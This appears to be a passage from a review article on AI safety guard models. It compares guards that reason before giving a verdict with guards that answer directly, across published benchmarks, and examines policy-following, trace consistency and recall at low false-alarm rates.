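| | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
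|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The last two rows are the general models OpenAI made the guards from. Further training added 12 to 14 points on the multi-policy test, enough to pass gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model, but only about two and a half to four points on the public sets. The multi-policy figures look low partly because the scoring is strict. If errors were independent, a guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would score 48%.

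All six models reason before they answer, so the table shows the effect of the extra training but not whether the traces help.

OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be better for more complex risks. This is surprising because reasoning should help most with complex cases, and OpenAI itself recommended gpt-oss-safeguard in its announcement for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers. The better choice probably depends on how many labelled examples are available. A classifier with enough examples can learn distinctions that nobody wrote into the policy, but when examples are scarce, a guard has to rely on the written policy alone.

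Ovalle and colleagues' results fit the warning. Their company, Reflection, built Iris Content Guard, a direct guard that reads no policy. It learned the company's 14 categories of harm from 60,361 labelled records and 106,978 more scored by a larger model. On the company's own test of 3,195 user requests, Iris scored an F1 of 88.8%. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read the same policy in writing and ran at high effort, scored 76.5% (the smaller) and 74.7% (the larger). They wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless requests, compared with about 12% for Iris, so their lower F1 comes from missing harmful requests.

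The test favours Iris because the same company wrote the policy, trained the guard on it and built the test around it. But any operator with a settled policy and enough money to pay for labels could do the same.

A guard can also apply a policy without writing a reasoning trace. Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral, reads the policy and gives a one-token verdict. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, it scored 73.5% on requests and 71.0% on replies, while the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 76.5% and 67.9%. The two models differ in much besides the trace, but on this evidence a policy-reading guard doesn't obviously need a trace.

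### When rules depend on each other

Iris's categories are a flat list, whereas the forum policy has an exception and an exception to the exception. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models handle policies of this second kind. They paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies:

- The first has about 16 rules that a model can check independently.
- The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditional rules, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. It has about 29 rules.
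- The third has about 33 rules of the same types, rewritten in the vocabulary of a fictional framework so that the model can't fall back on familiar ideas of harm.

The model has to list every rule that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they checked. The table shows the share of conversations for which a model produced exactly the right list.

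| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When rules interact, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never gets the whole list of broken rules right, and strict scoring is only part of the reason. Of all the rules that either the guard or the answer key listed as broken, the share that appeared on only one of the two lists rose from 18% with independent rules to 52% with exceptions and conditions.

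The policies are also long. The exceptions and conditional rules alone add about 1,200 tokens, twice the maximum OpenAI's guide recommends for a whole policy. Some of the collapse may therefore come from length, and an operator who followed the guide might see a smaller one.

In the last row of the table, the experimenters asked about one rule at a time and organised the relevant parts of the policy beforehand. The guard then did nearly as well with exceptions and conditions as without them. So it can often apply an exception that is placed beside the rule it modifies, but it can't reliably find the relevant parts of the whole policy by itself. Asking about each rule separately takes about 29 calls per conversation.

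Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at low effort and at its highest setting, and scored the results with partial credit for near misses. Extra effort made little difference when the rules were independent, but it added 5.5 points when they had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points with the fictional framework. This supports the idea behind the forum example, that written reasoning helps most when a guard has to combine rules. However, GPT-5.5 is a general model, and the test had no condition without reasoning.

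When the rules were independent, models commonly made the mistake of matching words without checking who had said them or whether they were part of a denial. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim that it had only reported or had rejected. When rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the condition wasn't met. On the forum, a guard that made this mistake might allow any bakery's address, even if the baker hadn't published it.

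### Training a guard to follow the policy

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to train a guard to base its judgments more closely on the policy it receives. The guard judges records of AI agents, which can send documents or change files as well as talk. Some of its training examples come in sets that differ only in a permission or exception in the policy, and others in sets that differ only in the agent's behavior. For example, an agent that tries and fails to delete a file breaks a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them, so a guard that ignores the policy can't judge both cases correctly.

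The four-billion-parameter AdaGuard gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 89.3% of Feng and colleagues' own test records, compared with 59.0% for the fixed-policy guard it started from and 67.3% for DynaGuard, a rival of the same size. On DynaBench, a test from DynaGuard's developers, AdaGuard's accuracy was 71.8% and DynaGuard's was 74.2%. Each guard beat the other on its own developers' test, so there is not yet evidence that either can follow whatever policy an operator writes.

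AdaGuard writes an analysis and then lists the broken rules. As with RSafe, the reward does not depend on whether the analysis is correct, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two ways for the reasoning to fail

Writing a trace introduces two new places for error. The trace may misapply the policy, or the verdict may not follow from the trace.

OpenAI acknowledges the first problem in gpt-oss-safeguard. It chose not to train the model's traces towards any particular content, and it warns that they can include invented material that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. In a trace about Dana's bakery, for example, the model might cite a forum rule against criticising local businesses when no such rule exists.

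Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, set out to measure and reduce both problems. They describe a reasoning guard's work as a chain,

C → R → Y

where C is the policy (they call it a safety constitution), R the reasoning trace and Y the verdict. A judge, itself a language model, scores each link from 1 to 10. With X for the content, the scores are

S_pg = J_pg(C, X, R)

S_de = J_de(R, Y)

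S_pec = λ·S_pg + (1 − λ)·S_de

The first score, policy grounding, is high if the trace identifies the risk, cites or paraphrases the right rule, and connects that rule to the content. The second, decision entailment, is high if the verdict follows from the trace, and between 1 and 3 if the verdict outright contradicts it. The third, policy execution consistency, is an average of the first two, weighted by λ, which is between 0 and 1.

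When decision entailment falls below a chosen threshold, the case counts as one of two errors. In under-enforcement, the trace supports an "unsafe" verdict but the guard outputs "safe", so harmful content gets through. In over-enforcement, the trace supports a "safe" verdict but the guard outputs "unsafe", so the system may block something harmless. Here is how a guard might handle the post about Dana, which breaks the forum's policy.

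| What the trace concludes | Verdict | Policy grounding | Decision entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 cancels the exception, so the post breaks rule 1 | Harmful | High | High |
| Rule 3 cancels the exception, so the post breaks rule 1 | Unharmful | High | Low: under-enforcement |
| The address is public, so rule 2 allows the post | Unharmful | Low | High |
| The address is public, so rule 2 allows the post | Harmful | Low | Low: over-enforcement |

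In the third row, the verdict follows from a misreading of the policy. In the fourth, the guard's verdict contradicts its trace but is correct. Making every verdict match its trace would therefore correct the verdict in the second row but make the one in the fourth wrong.

A bar chart from Wang and colleagues shows that a guard trained in the ordinary way on a teacher's traces makes both errors. They are rarer after the first stage of the remedy and rarer still after the second. Wang and colleagues also find that guards have a lower F1 on examples where consistency is low. This doesn't show that inconsistency causes wrong verdicts, because a confusing message could easily produce both an inconsistent trace and a wrong verdict.

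### ConsisGuard's remedy

The first stage changes the training data. A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, receives a policy covering 25 categories of risk, content from GuardReasoner's training set, and the correct label, and writes a trace. The judge scores each trace, and Wang and colleagues keep only those whose consistency score reaches a threshold. The guard then learns to reproduce these traces and their labels by minimising a loss L_sft, as in GuardReasoner's first stage. The teacher still has the label before it writes the trace, but the filter should at least remove traces that cite the wrong rule or fail to support the label.

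The second stage works on the guard's internals. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues use causal tracing, which estimates how much each component affects the output, to find the heads that matter most for writing the trace and those that matter most for the verdict. They add up the average activity of each group to get two vectors, v_R for the trace and v_Y for the verdict. They also compute reference versions, v_R* and v_Y*, from examples with high consistency scores. Training then pulls the guard's vectors towards the references:

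L_fc = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The third term is zero if both vectors have moved away from their references by the same amount in the same direction, and it grows as their movements diverge. It is meant to preserve the relation between reasoning and verdict. The full loss is

L = L_sft + α·L_fc + γ·L_ref

where L_ref keeps the guard's outputs close to those of a frozen copy from the first stage, and α and γ set the weights.

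The table gives average F1 over five sets of prompts and five sets of replies.

| | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8B, built on Llama | 80.82% | 81.22% |
| ConsisGuard, 7B, built on Qwen | 81.58% | 81.65% |
| The same without the second stage | 81.10% | 80.78% |
| ConsisGuard, 8B, built on Llama | 80.59% | 80.86% |

In the headline comparison, ConsisGuard leads GuardReasoner by 0.76 points on prompts and 0.43 on replies. Those leads are small given how often human labellers disagree about these test sets, and the two guards use different base models. When Wang and colleagues built ConsisGuard on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model that GuardReasoner uses, it scored slightly lower than GuardReasoner on both prompts and replies. The three-billion-parameter Llama versions show the same pattern. These results are not good evidence that ConsisGuard's method produces more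 accurate verdicts than GuardReasoner's.

The second stage adds about half a point on prompts and nearly a point on replies. The filter in the first stage has a clearer effect. Removing its policy-grounding score lowers F1 on prompts by 1.7 points, and removing its entailment score lowers it by 0.7. Whether the training traces apply the policy correctly seems to matter more than how well they support the label.

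Moderators who read the traces might still value a more consistent guard, even with no gain in F1. The second stage raises the average consistency score on prompts from 9.11 to 9.39. But the untrained base model scores 8.02 in one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and 8.39 in another, so a difference of 0.28 may not mean much. The consistency score was also used to select the training traces, and a guard that imitates traces the judge rated highly will tend to get high scores from that judge.

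Higher consistency also does not guarantee higher accuracy. In one comparison, the team replaced ConsisGuard's second stage with direct preference optimisation, which GuardReasoner uses in its own second stage. The resulting guard was more consistent than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts) but had a lower F1 (80.69% against 81.58%). A guard can follow its own reasoning more closely without reasoning any better, as in the third row of the forum table.

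All of these experiments use one policy. Wang and colleagues state that ConsisGuard receives the policy whenever it runs, but the prompt they publish for running it includes an instruction to follow the risk categories and doesn't list them. It is not yet known whether ConsisGuard would stay consistent under a policy it hadn't trained on.

### Citing the right evidence

Wang and colleagues' judge assesses whether a trace makes sense as an argument. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a guard can point to the words that make the content harmful, which is easier to check. The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, many of them disguised with jailbreaks, and 5,000 sets of reasoning and replies that four chatbots wrote in response. Three large models labelled each text as safe or unsafe and quoted the passages that justified the label. On 1,000 examples, human annotators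 agreed closely with the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.84).

Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards, but only four, from three families, explain their verdicts. The label columns below give F1 for the safe-or-unsafe verdict, and the evidence columns give the overlap between the words a guard cited and the reference passages.

| | Prompts: label | Prompts: evidence | Replies: label | Replies: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
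| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 11.7% | 86.1% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 10.7% | 81.4% | 9.9% |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 13.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that guards struggle to find the evidence for their own verdicts. The gap is striking, but the measure exaggerates it. If ê is the set of words the guard cites and e the reference passage, the score for one example is

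TokenF1 = 2 × |ê ∩ e| ÷ (|ê| + |e|)

Suppose the reference passage has ten words and the guard writes a 60-word explanation that quotes all ten. If the whole explanation counts as its evidence, the score is 2 × 10 ÷ 70, or 29%. An explanation that describes the harm accurately in its own words could score close to zero. The low scores therefore reflect both real failures and a difference in format, and a better test would require each guard to copy out the offending passage.

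In another test, which doesn't have this problem, they asked four families of guards which of nine risk categories a prompt belonged to. The best, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, had an F1 of 62.3%, well below its 87.0% for judging whether prompts were harmful at all. Some categories overlap, so a few of these errors may be debatable. But a moderator who uses the category to look up the broken rule will often find the wrong one, even when the guard was right to flag the prompt.

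In some of the team's case studies, gpt-oss-safeguard misapplied its policy. In one, it flagged a harmless question about investment products because it treated a general overview as unqualified financial advice. In another, it passed sexual material that the annotators had labelled unsafe, on the grounds that the text was meant to be funny. In both cases the verdict followed from the explanation, so checking only whether the two were consistent would have missed the error.

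## Whether reasoning makes verdicts more accurate

Differences other than reasoning can explain why a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict outscores one that doesn't. GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3, for example, also differ in their training data.

A same-base comparison removes these differences by training two guards from the same base model on the same labelled examples. One guard writes a trace before its verdict and the other writes only the verdict, so any consistent gap between them must come from the traces.

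ThinkGuard and ARBITER include small comparisons of this kind with ordinary fine-tuning, and in most of them verdicts were more accurate without reasoning. Two other studies examine the question more closely and reach opposite conclusions.

### A small gain in *Safety Through Reasoning*

Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, on WildGuard's training set. The direct guard learned to write the labels, and the reasoning guard learned to write DeepSeek-R1's traces before the labels. The team repeated the main experiments with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google.

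The table gives F1 scores for detecting harm. Aegis 2.0 is Nvidia's own dataset, SimpleSafetyTests contains plainly harmful requests, and JailbreakBench is for testing jailbreaks.

| | Llama 8B, direct | Llama 8B, reasoning | Gemma 4B, direct | Gemma 4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 72.4% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 75.8% |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 71.7% | 72.5% | 67.2% | 72.7% |
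| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.5% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 84.2% | 83.8% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| XSTest, replies | 87.9% | 93.8% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| JailbreakBench, replies | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| WildGuardTest, replies | 77.1% | 78.5% | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | 81.2% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
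| Average | 83.2% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 83.0% |

Reasoning raised average F1 by 0.9 points on Llama and 2.3 on Gemma. The whole gain on Llama came from two test sets. F1 rose by 6.9 points on OpenAI Moderation and 5.9 on XSTest, but fell by an average of 0.7 on the other seven. Sreedhar and colleagues describe these two as harder, adversarial tests. That description fits XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, better than OpenAI Moderation, which collects texts from web pages and language models.

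The 0.9-point lead might not recur with a newly trained pair of guards. The team ran each reasoning guard four times on every test item and got nearly the same averages, but this measures only the randomness in a trained guard's output. Training adds more randomness. When the team trained reasoning guards on four different random samples of 5,000 examples, the guards' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

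### Few examples and short traces

Sreedhar and colleagues also claim that reasoning guards need far less training data than direct guards. With 500 random examples, the reasoning guard averaged 74.6%, below the base model's 77.4% with no guard training. The average rose to 78.0% with 1,000 examples, 82.8% with 2,500 and 84.0% with 5,000, almost the same as with the full set of about 87,000. Training on a fixed set of 500 examples for 50 passes instead of the usual five also raised the average to 82.8%.

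So 5,000 traces are enough for this base model, which is useful to know when each trace has to come from a very large teacher. But the team didn't train a direct guard on the same small samples for comparison, and a direct guard may level off early too. In Na's study, one trained on a quarter of the data, about 32,000 examples, scored within 1.5 points of the same model trained on all of it.

The length of the trace made little difference on the standard tests. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had the model compress them to between one and ten sentences, then trained a guard on each version. With one-sentence traces of about 15 tokens, the Llama guard averaged 84.1%, the same as with the full traces. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, longer traces usually go with better answers. If long traces helped a guard by giving it more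 steps to compute, cutting 95% of those steps should have lowered its score. Most items in these tests probably need very few steps.

### Policies the guard was not trained on

Reasoning seems more useful when the policy is new. Sreedhar and colleagues tested their guards on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail has four, including bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has five, for settings such as a game, a prosecutor's office and a film production, where slurs or graphic violence may be acceptable. To apply these policies, a guard has to set aside what it learned in training.

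On Llama, reasoning raised the average F1 over both sets from 84.5% to 87.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 81.8% to 88.2%, with the largest improvement on the game policy (72.0% to 86.5%). F1 on DynaGuardrail rose by only half a point, which the team attributes to its overlap with the policy used in training. One-sentence traces did worse than full ones here, at 85.4%.

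Reasoning helped Gemma much less, raising its average on custom policies from 83.1% to 83.4%. Its score on CoSA improved by about two points, but its F1 on the tax policy dropped from 87.4% to 74.5%. One-sentence traces also did slightly better than full ones on average, the reverse of the result on Llama.

CoSA is also a small test. Scores on its language-learning policy move in large steps (94.4%, 97.3%, 100%), which suggests that it has only a couple of dozen harmful items. The Llama guard's CoSA average had a standard deviation of two points across runs. The six-point gain is still larger than that much noise would normally produce, but it comes from one base model.

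Better training data helped about as much as reasoning did. Sreedhar and colleagues added reasoning traces for 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot must stay on permitted topics. For the guard trained on 5,000 examples, this raised the custom-policy average from 87.1% to 89.3%. They didn't train a direct guard on the same conversations, and it might have gained as much.

### No gain on GuardReasoner's training data

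Na ran the comparison on the 127,465 examples that Liu and colleagues used to train GuardReasoner. Each example includes a reasoning trace from GPT-4o, so Na could train one guard on the traces and labels and another on the labels alone, with the same optimiser and training schedule. Na trained every guard three times from different random starting points. The scores are averages over prompts, replies and refusals.

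| | Parameters | F1 with traces | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90% |

The traces made no measurable difference on Llama, but they lowered F1 by seven points on T5, an older and much smaller model. Na suspects exposure bias. In training, the model continues from the teacher's correct text, but in use it continues from its own, where an early mistake can lead to others. A 220-million-parameter model makes many such mistakes. Na treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only, which seems right, since T5 is an unlikely choice for a reasoning guard.

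LeanGuard, Na's guard built on ModernBERT, has the best score. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once, so each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. It generates no text, and three small classifiers on top of it produce the three labels. LeanGuard also scores higher than the published GuardReasoner models with one and three billion parameters (82.05% and 82.50%).

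LeanGuard's result shows that a small direct guard can match these reasoning guards on the usual tests. It doesn't isolate reasoning, because ModernBERT differs from Llama in architecture and pretraining, as Na acknowledges. Only the first two rows of the table do that, and their limits are considerable:

- The Llama model has 1.24 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought first proved its worth in much larger models, and a small one may write traces too poor to help. Na's conclusion extends the finding to three billion parameters, but Na trained no three-billion-parameter guard on labels alone.
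- Each guard went through the data once, and Na trained the Llama guards with adapters, small sets of added weights, while leaving the original weights frozen. Learning to write a good trace may take more training than learning to write a label. The published one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had the full recipe, including HS-DPO, and its lead over the label-only Llama guard is still only 0.63 points.
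- The test sets are public and mostly short. LeanGuard matched the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner when it could read no more than 512 tokens of each item, so these tests say little about long conversations or long policies.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Reasoning traces might protect a guard from wrong labels if having to produce an argument for a label made the guard less likely to learn a wrong one. They might also do harm, because a teacher model given a wrong label writes an argument for it. Na randomly flipped a share of the training labels and retrained two direct guards.

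| Labels flipped | None | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04% | 82.16% | 81.54% | 80.56% |
| T5, labels only | 80.02% | 78.68% | 76.99% | 75.43% |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost about 1.6. Neither model reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning guard would have lost more or less. Na still concludes that a heavier reasoning guard isn't the more robust choice, arguing that if the trace rarely changes the verdict, as Na's other tests suggest, it will rarely correct an error that the guard learned from a bad label.

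Random flips also harm the model less than real labelling errors do. When the flips are random, most examples similar to a mislabelled one still have the right label, and the model can learn from those. If annotators all misread a rule the same way, they will mislabel the similar examples too.

### What chain-of-thought helps with in general

Na expected no gain, largely because of earlier work outside safety. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. On average, chain-of-thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, scores averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

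They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning, where the model turns the question into a short program or a set of logical statements, and execution, where it works out the answer. Most of the gain usually came from execution, because chain-of-thought let the model carry out the plan one step at a time and keep track of the results. Ordinary software usually executed the plan better than the model did.

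Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system. Deciding whether a request for someone's security questions is malicious doesn't fit one. The forum policy on home addresses comes closer, because its verdict follows by simple logic from three facts. Sprague and colleagues place murder mysteries in a similar middle ground. Deciding whether a suspect had a motive, the means and an opportunity takes common sense, but a simple rule combines the answers. Chain-of-thought gave moderate gains on these mysteries. By analogy, it should help little when a guard judges blunt requests under a familiar policy, and more when the guard must combine rules.

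The analogy is limited because Sprague and colleagues tested prompting, not models trained on reasoning traces for a particular task. They suggest that such training might extend the benefit more widely.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Na's two Llama guards differ by 0.07 points, but each was trained only three times, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of half a point. Sreedhar and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 on their larger Llama model by comparing a single pair of guards.

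Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how familiar the test items were. Sreedhar and colleagues trained only on WildGuard's data. On WildGuard's own test prompts and replies, reasoning added an average of about half a point with either base model. On the seven other test sets, it added 1.0 point with Llama and 2.8 with Gemma. Na trained guards on the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard, BeaverTails and Aegis, and roughly 70% of Na's test prompts come from those same datasets. If reasoning helps mostly with unfamiliar content, Na's experiment would show a smaller gain.

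Untrained models fit this explanation, since all content is unfamiliar to them. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* reports that reasoning raised GPT-4o's F1 on prompts from 69.6% to 77.7%, a far larger gain than in either same-base study. A model without labelled examples has to work out what the policy means for each prompt, whereas a trained guard has already learned much of this. But GPT-4o's refusals to classify make its score harder to interpret, and Chegini and colleagues found mixed results in eight other untrained models, from a loss of about two points in accuracy to a gain of 11. Training in general reasoning also does not replace training as a guard. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 68.4% on Sreedhar and colleagues' standard tests, nine points below the ordinary Llama model.

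The training loss may also hide a benefit of reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on GuardReasoner's data gives the labels only about a fifteenth of the total weight, the kind of dilution that Islam and colleagues designed ARBITER's loss to correct. Na's reasoning guard might therefore have gained accuracy from its traces and lost as much through weaker training on the labels. Dilution can't be the full explanation, though, because Sreedhar and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning, with longer traces, and still saw a small gain.

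Na offers another possibility, that current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. As evidence, Na reports that a single number computed from LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926. But training an encoder as a classifier is meant to produce a representation that separates the classes, so this result is weak evidence that the items themselves are easy.

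Good guards still score only 80% to 85%, so the tests are not easy in that sense. Many of the remaining errors may be disputes about the label, given how often human annotators disagree. Reasoning cannot recover a label that reasonable people would dispute, so a test set can have few multi-step problems and still be impossible to score well on.

### Learning from traces without writing them

A guard may benefit from traces during training even if it never writes one afterwards. To separate the two effects, let A be the score of a guard trained on labels alone, B the score of a guard trained partly on traces but giving its verdict directly, and C the score of that same guard when it writes a trace first. Then

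C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The first bracket is the gain from training on traces, and the second is the gain from writing them. Sreedhar and colleagues built a guard that supplies both B and C. They trained it with traces on a random half of the examples and without traces on the other half. They put a marker at the start of each prompt to tell it whether to write a trace.

| | A: labels only | B: dual-mode, no trace | C: dual-mode, with trace |
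|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard tests | 83.2% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 4B, standard tests | 80.7% | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Llama 8B, custom policies | 84.5% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 4B, custom policies | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

On the standard tests, the Llama guard's entire gain came from training on reasoning traces. It scored 79.6% on OpenAI Moderation without writing any reasoning, compared with 72.4% for the guard trained on labels alone. Gemma gained from both training on traces and writing them, and somewhat more from writing. Under custom policies, writing a trace helped both models a little.

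ThinkGuard fits this picture, since training on critiques improved its verdicts even though it gives the verdict first. Two guards that learn from traces but replace them with internal computation fit it too. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* describes one of them, CoLaGuard, which first learns to write GuardReasoner's traces. Its developers then remove the written steps one stage at a time and let the model pass its internal state forward instead, until six of these internal steps replace the whole trace. The eight-billion-parameter CoLaGuard has an average F1 of 84.2% over five sets of prompts, compared with 84.4% for GuardReasoner.

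*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, which replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 learned tokens appended to the prompt: eight for the safe hypothesis, eight for the unsafe one and 16 for the deliberation. The model reads all 32 in a single pass. Training pulls its internal representation of each group towards ARBITER's representation of the corresponding text. LR-Guard has a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of nine comparisons, and it also does slightly better on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. Its average lead over the nine comparisons is about 0.2 points, so the two appear equally accurate.

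Islam and colleagues don't report a version of LR-Guard trained on labels alone, so its performance may not come from the traces. Their results suggest that a guard can omit the written text without losing accuracy, at least for traces like ARBITER's.

### Where a gain repeats

OpenAI Moderation is the only test set on which reasoning has repeatedly produced large gains. F1 rose by 6.9 points for Sreedhar and colleagues' Llama guard, 10.1 for their Gemma guard and 14.5 for GPT-4o. When Chegini and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama guard on GuardReasoner's traces, it classified 81.4% of the set correctly with reasoning and 66.6% with reasoning switched off. The set consists largely of passages of text rather than chatbot requests, and OpenAI labelled it under its own policy, so a guard trained on chatbot conversations has to adapt to both the type of text and the policy.

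Even this gain may not mean that reasoning helps a guard tell harmful texts from harmless ones. In Chegini and colleagues' experiment, the guard ranked texts from the same set better without reasoning (AUROC of 0.950, against 0.921 with reasoning), but its threshold between safe and unsafe was in the wrong place. An operator with a few labelled examples could perhaps get much of the same improvement by moving the threshold.

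The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning helps guards judge alarming words in harmless contexts. On XSTest, which tests for this, reasoning raised the scores of Sreedhar and colleagues' Llama guard by 5.9 points and their Gemma guard by 0.8, but it made Chegini and colleagues' guard 11 points less accurate. Reasoning also raised scores with both of Sreedhar and colleagues' base models on CoSA, which tests policies that contradict ordinary ideas of harm, by 6.4 and 1.9 points. Such policies are the most promising case for reasoning, but the evidence comes from one small test set.

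Developers most often recommend reasoning for cases of implicit harm or ambiguous intent. Islam and colleagues designed ARBITER with ambiguous prompts in mind, but they averaged the small lead of its two-sided traces over one-sided ones across all prompts, most of which may not be ambiguous. Neither Sreedhar and colleagues nor Na sorted their test items by how openly the harm is stated or how clear the user's intent is. A direct test would compare classifiers with and without reasoning, built on the same base model, on prompts like the one about the ex's email account, using labels from people who know the context.

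## Recall when few false alarms are allowed

Papers usually report a guard's F1 and accuracy at its default threshold, where it flags anything with a harm score above 0.5. At that threshold, the reasoning guard that Chegini and colleagues trained on GuardReasoner's data catches 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flags 15.3% of harmless ones. If an operator ran it on a million messages, 1% of them harmful, it would catch 7,690 of the 10,000 harmful messages and wrongly flag 151,470 harmless ones, about twenty for each harmful message it caught.

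Few operators could accept that. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard adapted to a local language context, reports from field use that false positives can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs. False alarms also add up over a conversation. A guard with a 1% false-positive rate that checks both sides of 20 exchanges makes 40 decisions. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt about a third (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of harmless conversations of that length.

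Any guard can raise fewer false alarms by flagging less. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, all four dedicated guards had lower false-alarm rates than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. A fair comparison therefore measures recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### The same million messages at 1%

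At a 1% false-positive rate, any guard raises 9,900 false alarms on the 990,000 harmless messages, but the number of harmful messages it catches depends heavily on whether it reasons. Chegini and colleagues measured recall for their trained guard with reasoning on and off, and the table applies their figures to the million messages.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Caught with reasoning | Caught without reasoning |
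|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 370 | 1,980 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 1,380 | 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,700 | 3,220 | 5,480 |
| 5% | 49,500 | 4,600 | 6,260 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, recall is 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. About two in seven flags are correct without reasoning, and about one in eight with it. To catch 4,000 harmful messages with reasoning, the operator would have to accept a false-positive rate of around 4%, which means about four times as many false alarms as at 1%.

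Recall on real traffic could differ from these figures, which are averages over nine test sets, weighted by size. Each set has its own threshold, chosen using the correct labels, but an operator has to choose one threshold for all traffic without seeing the labels in advance. Results on small sets are also unstable under a 1% limit. With 400 harmless items, the limit allows only four false alarms, so a few odd items can decide the result.

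### Nine models with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested nine models on safety, including the trained guard. The other eight had no training as guards. Five were ordinary language models, which the team prompted either to reason first or to answer directly. Three were large reasoning models, and the team switched off their reasoning by starting the output with an empty reasoning section.

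The harm score s is the probability of "Unsafe" as the verdict token, divided by the total probability of "Unsafe" and "Safe".

An operator who keeps only the label can't tune the guard, because every flagged item then has the same score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes sampled yes-or-no verdicts from its main comparisons because they contain many ties and lose most of the ranking information in the probabilities.

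| | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Recall at 1%, reasoning on | Recall at 1%, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained as a guard | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
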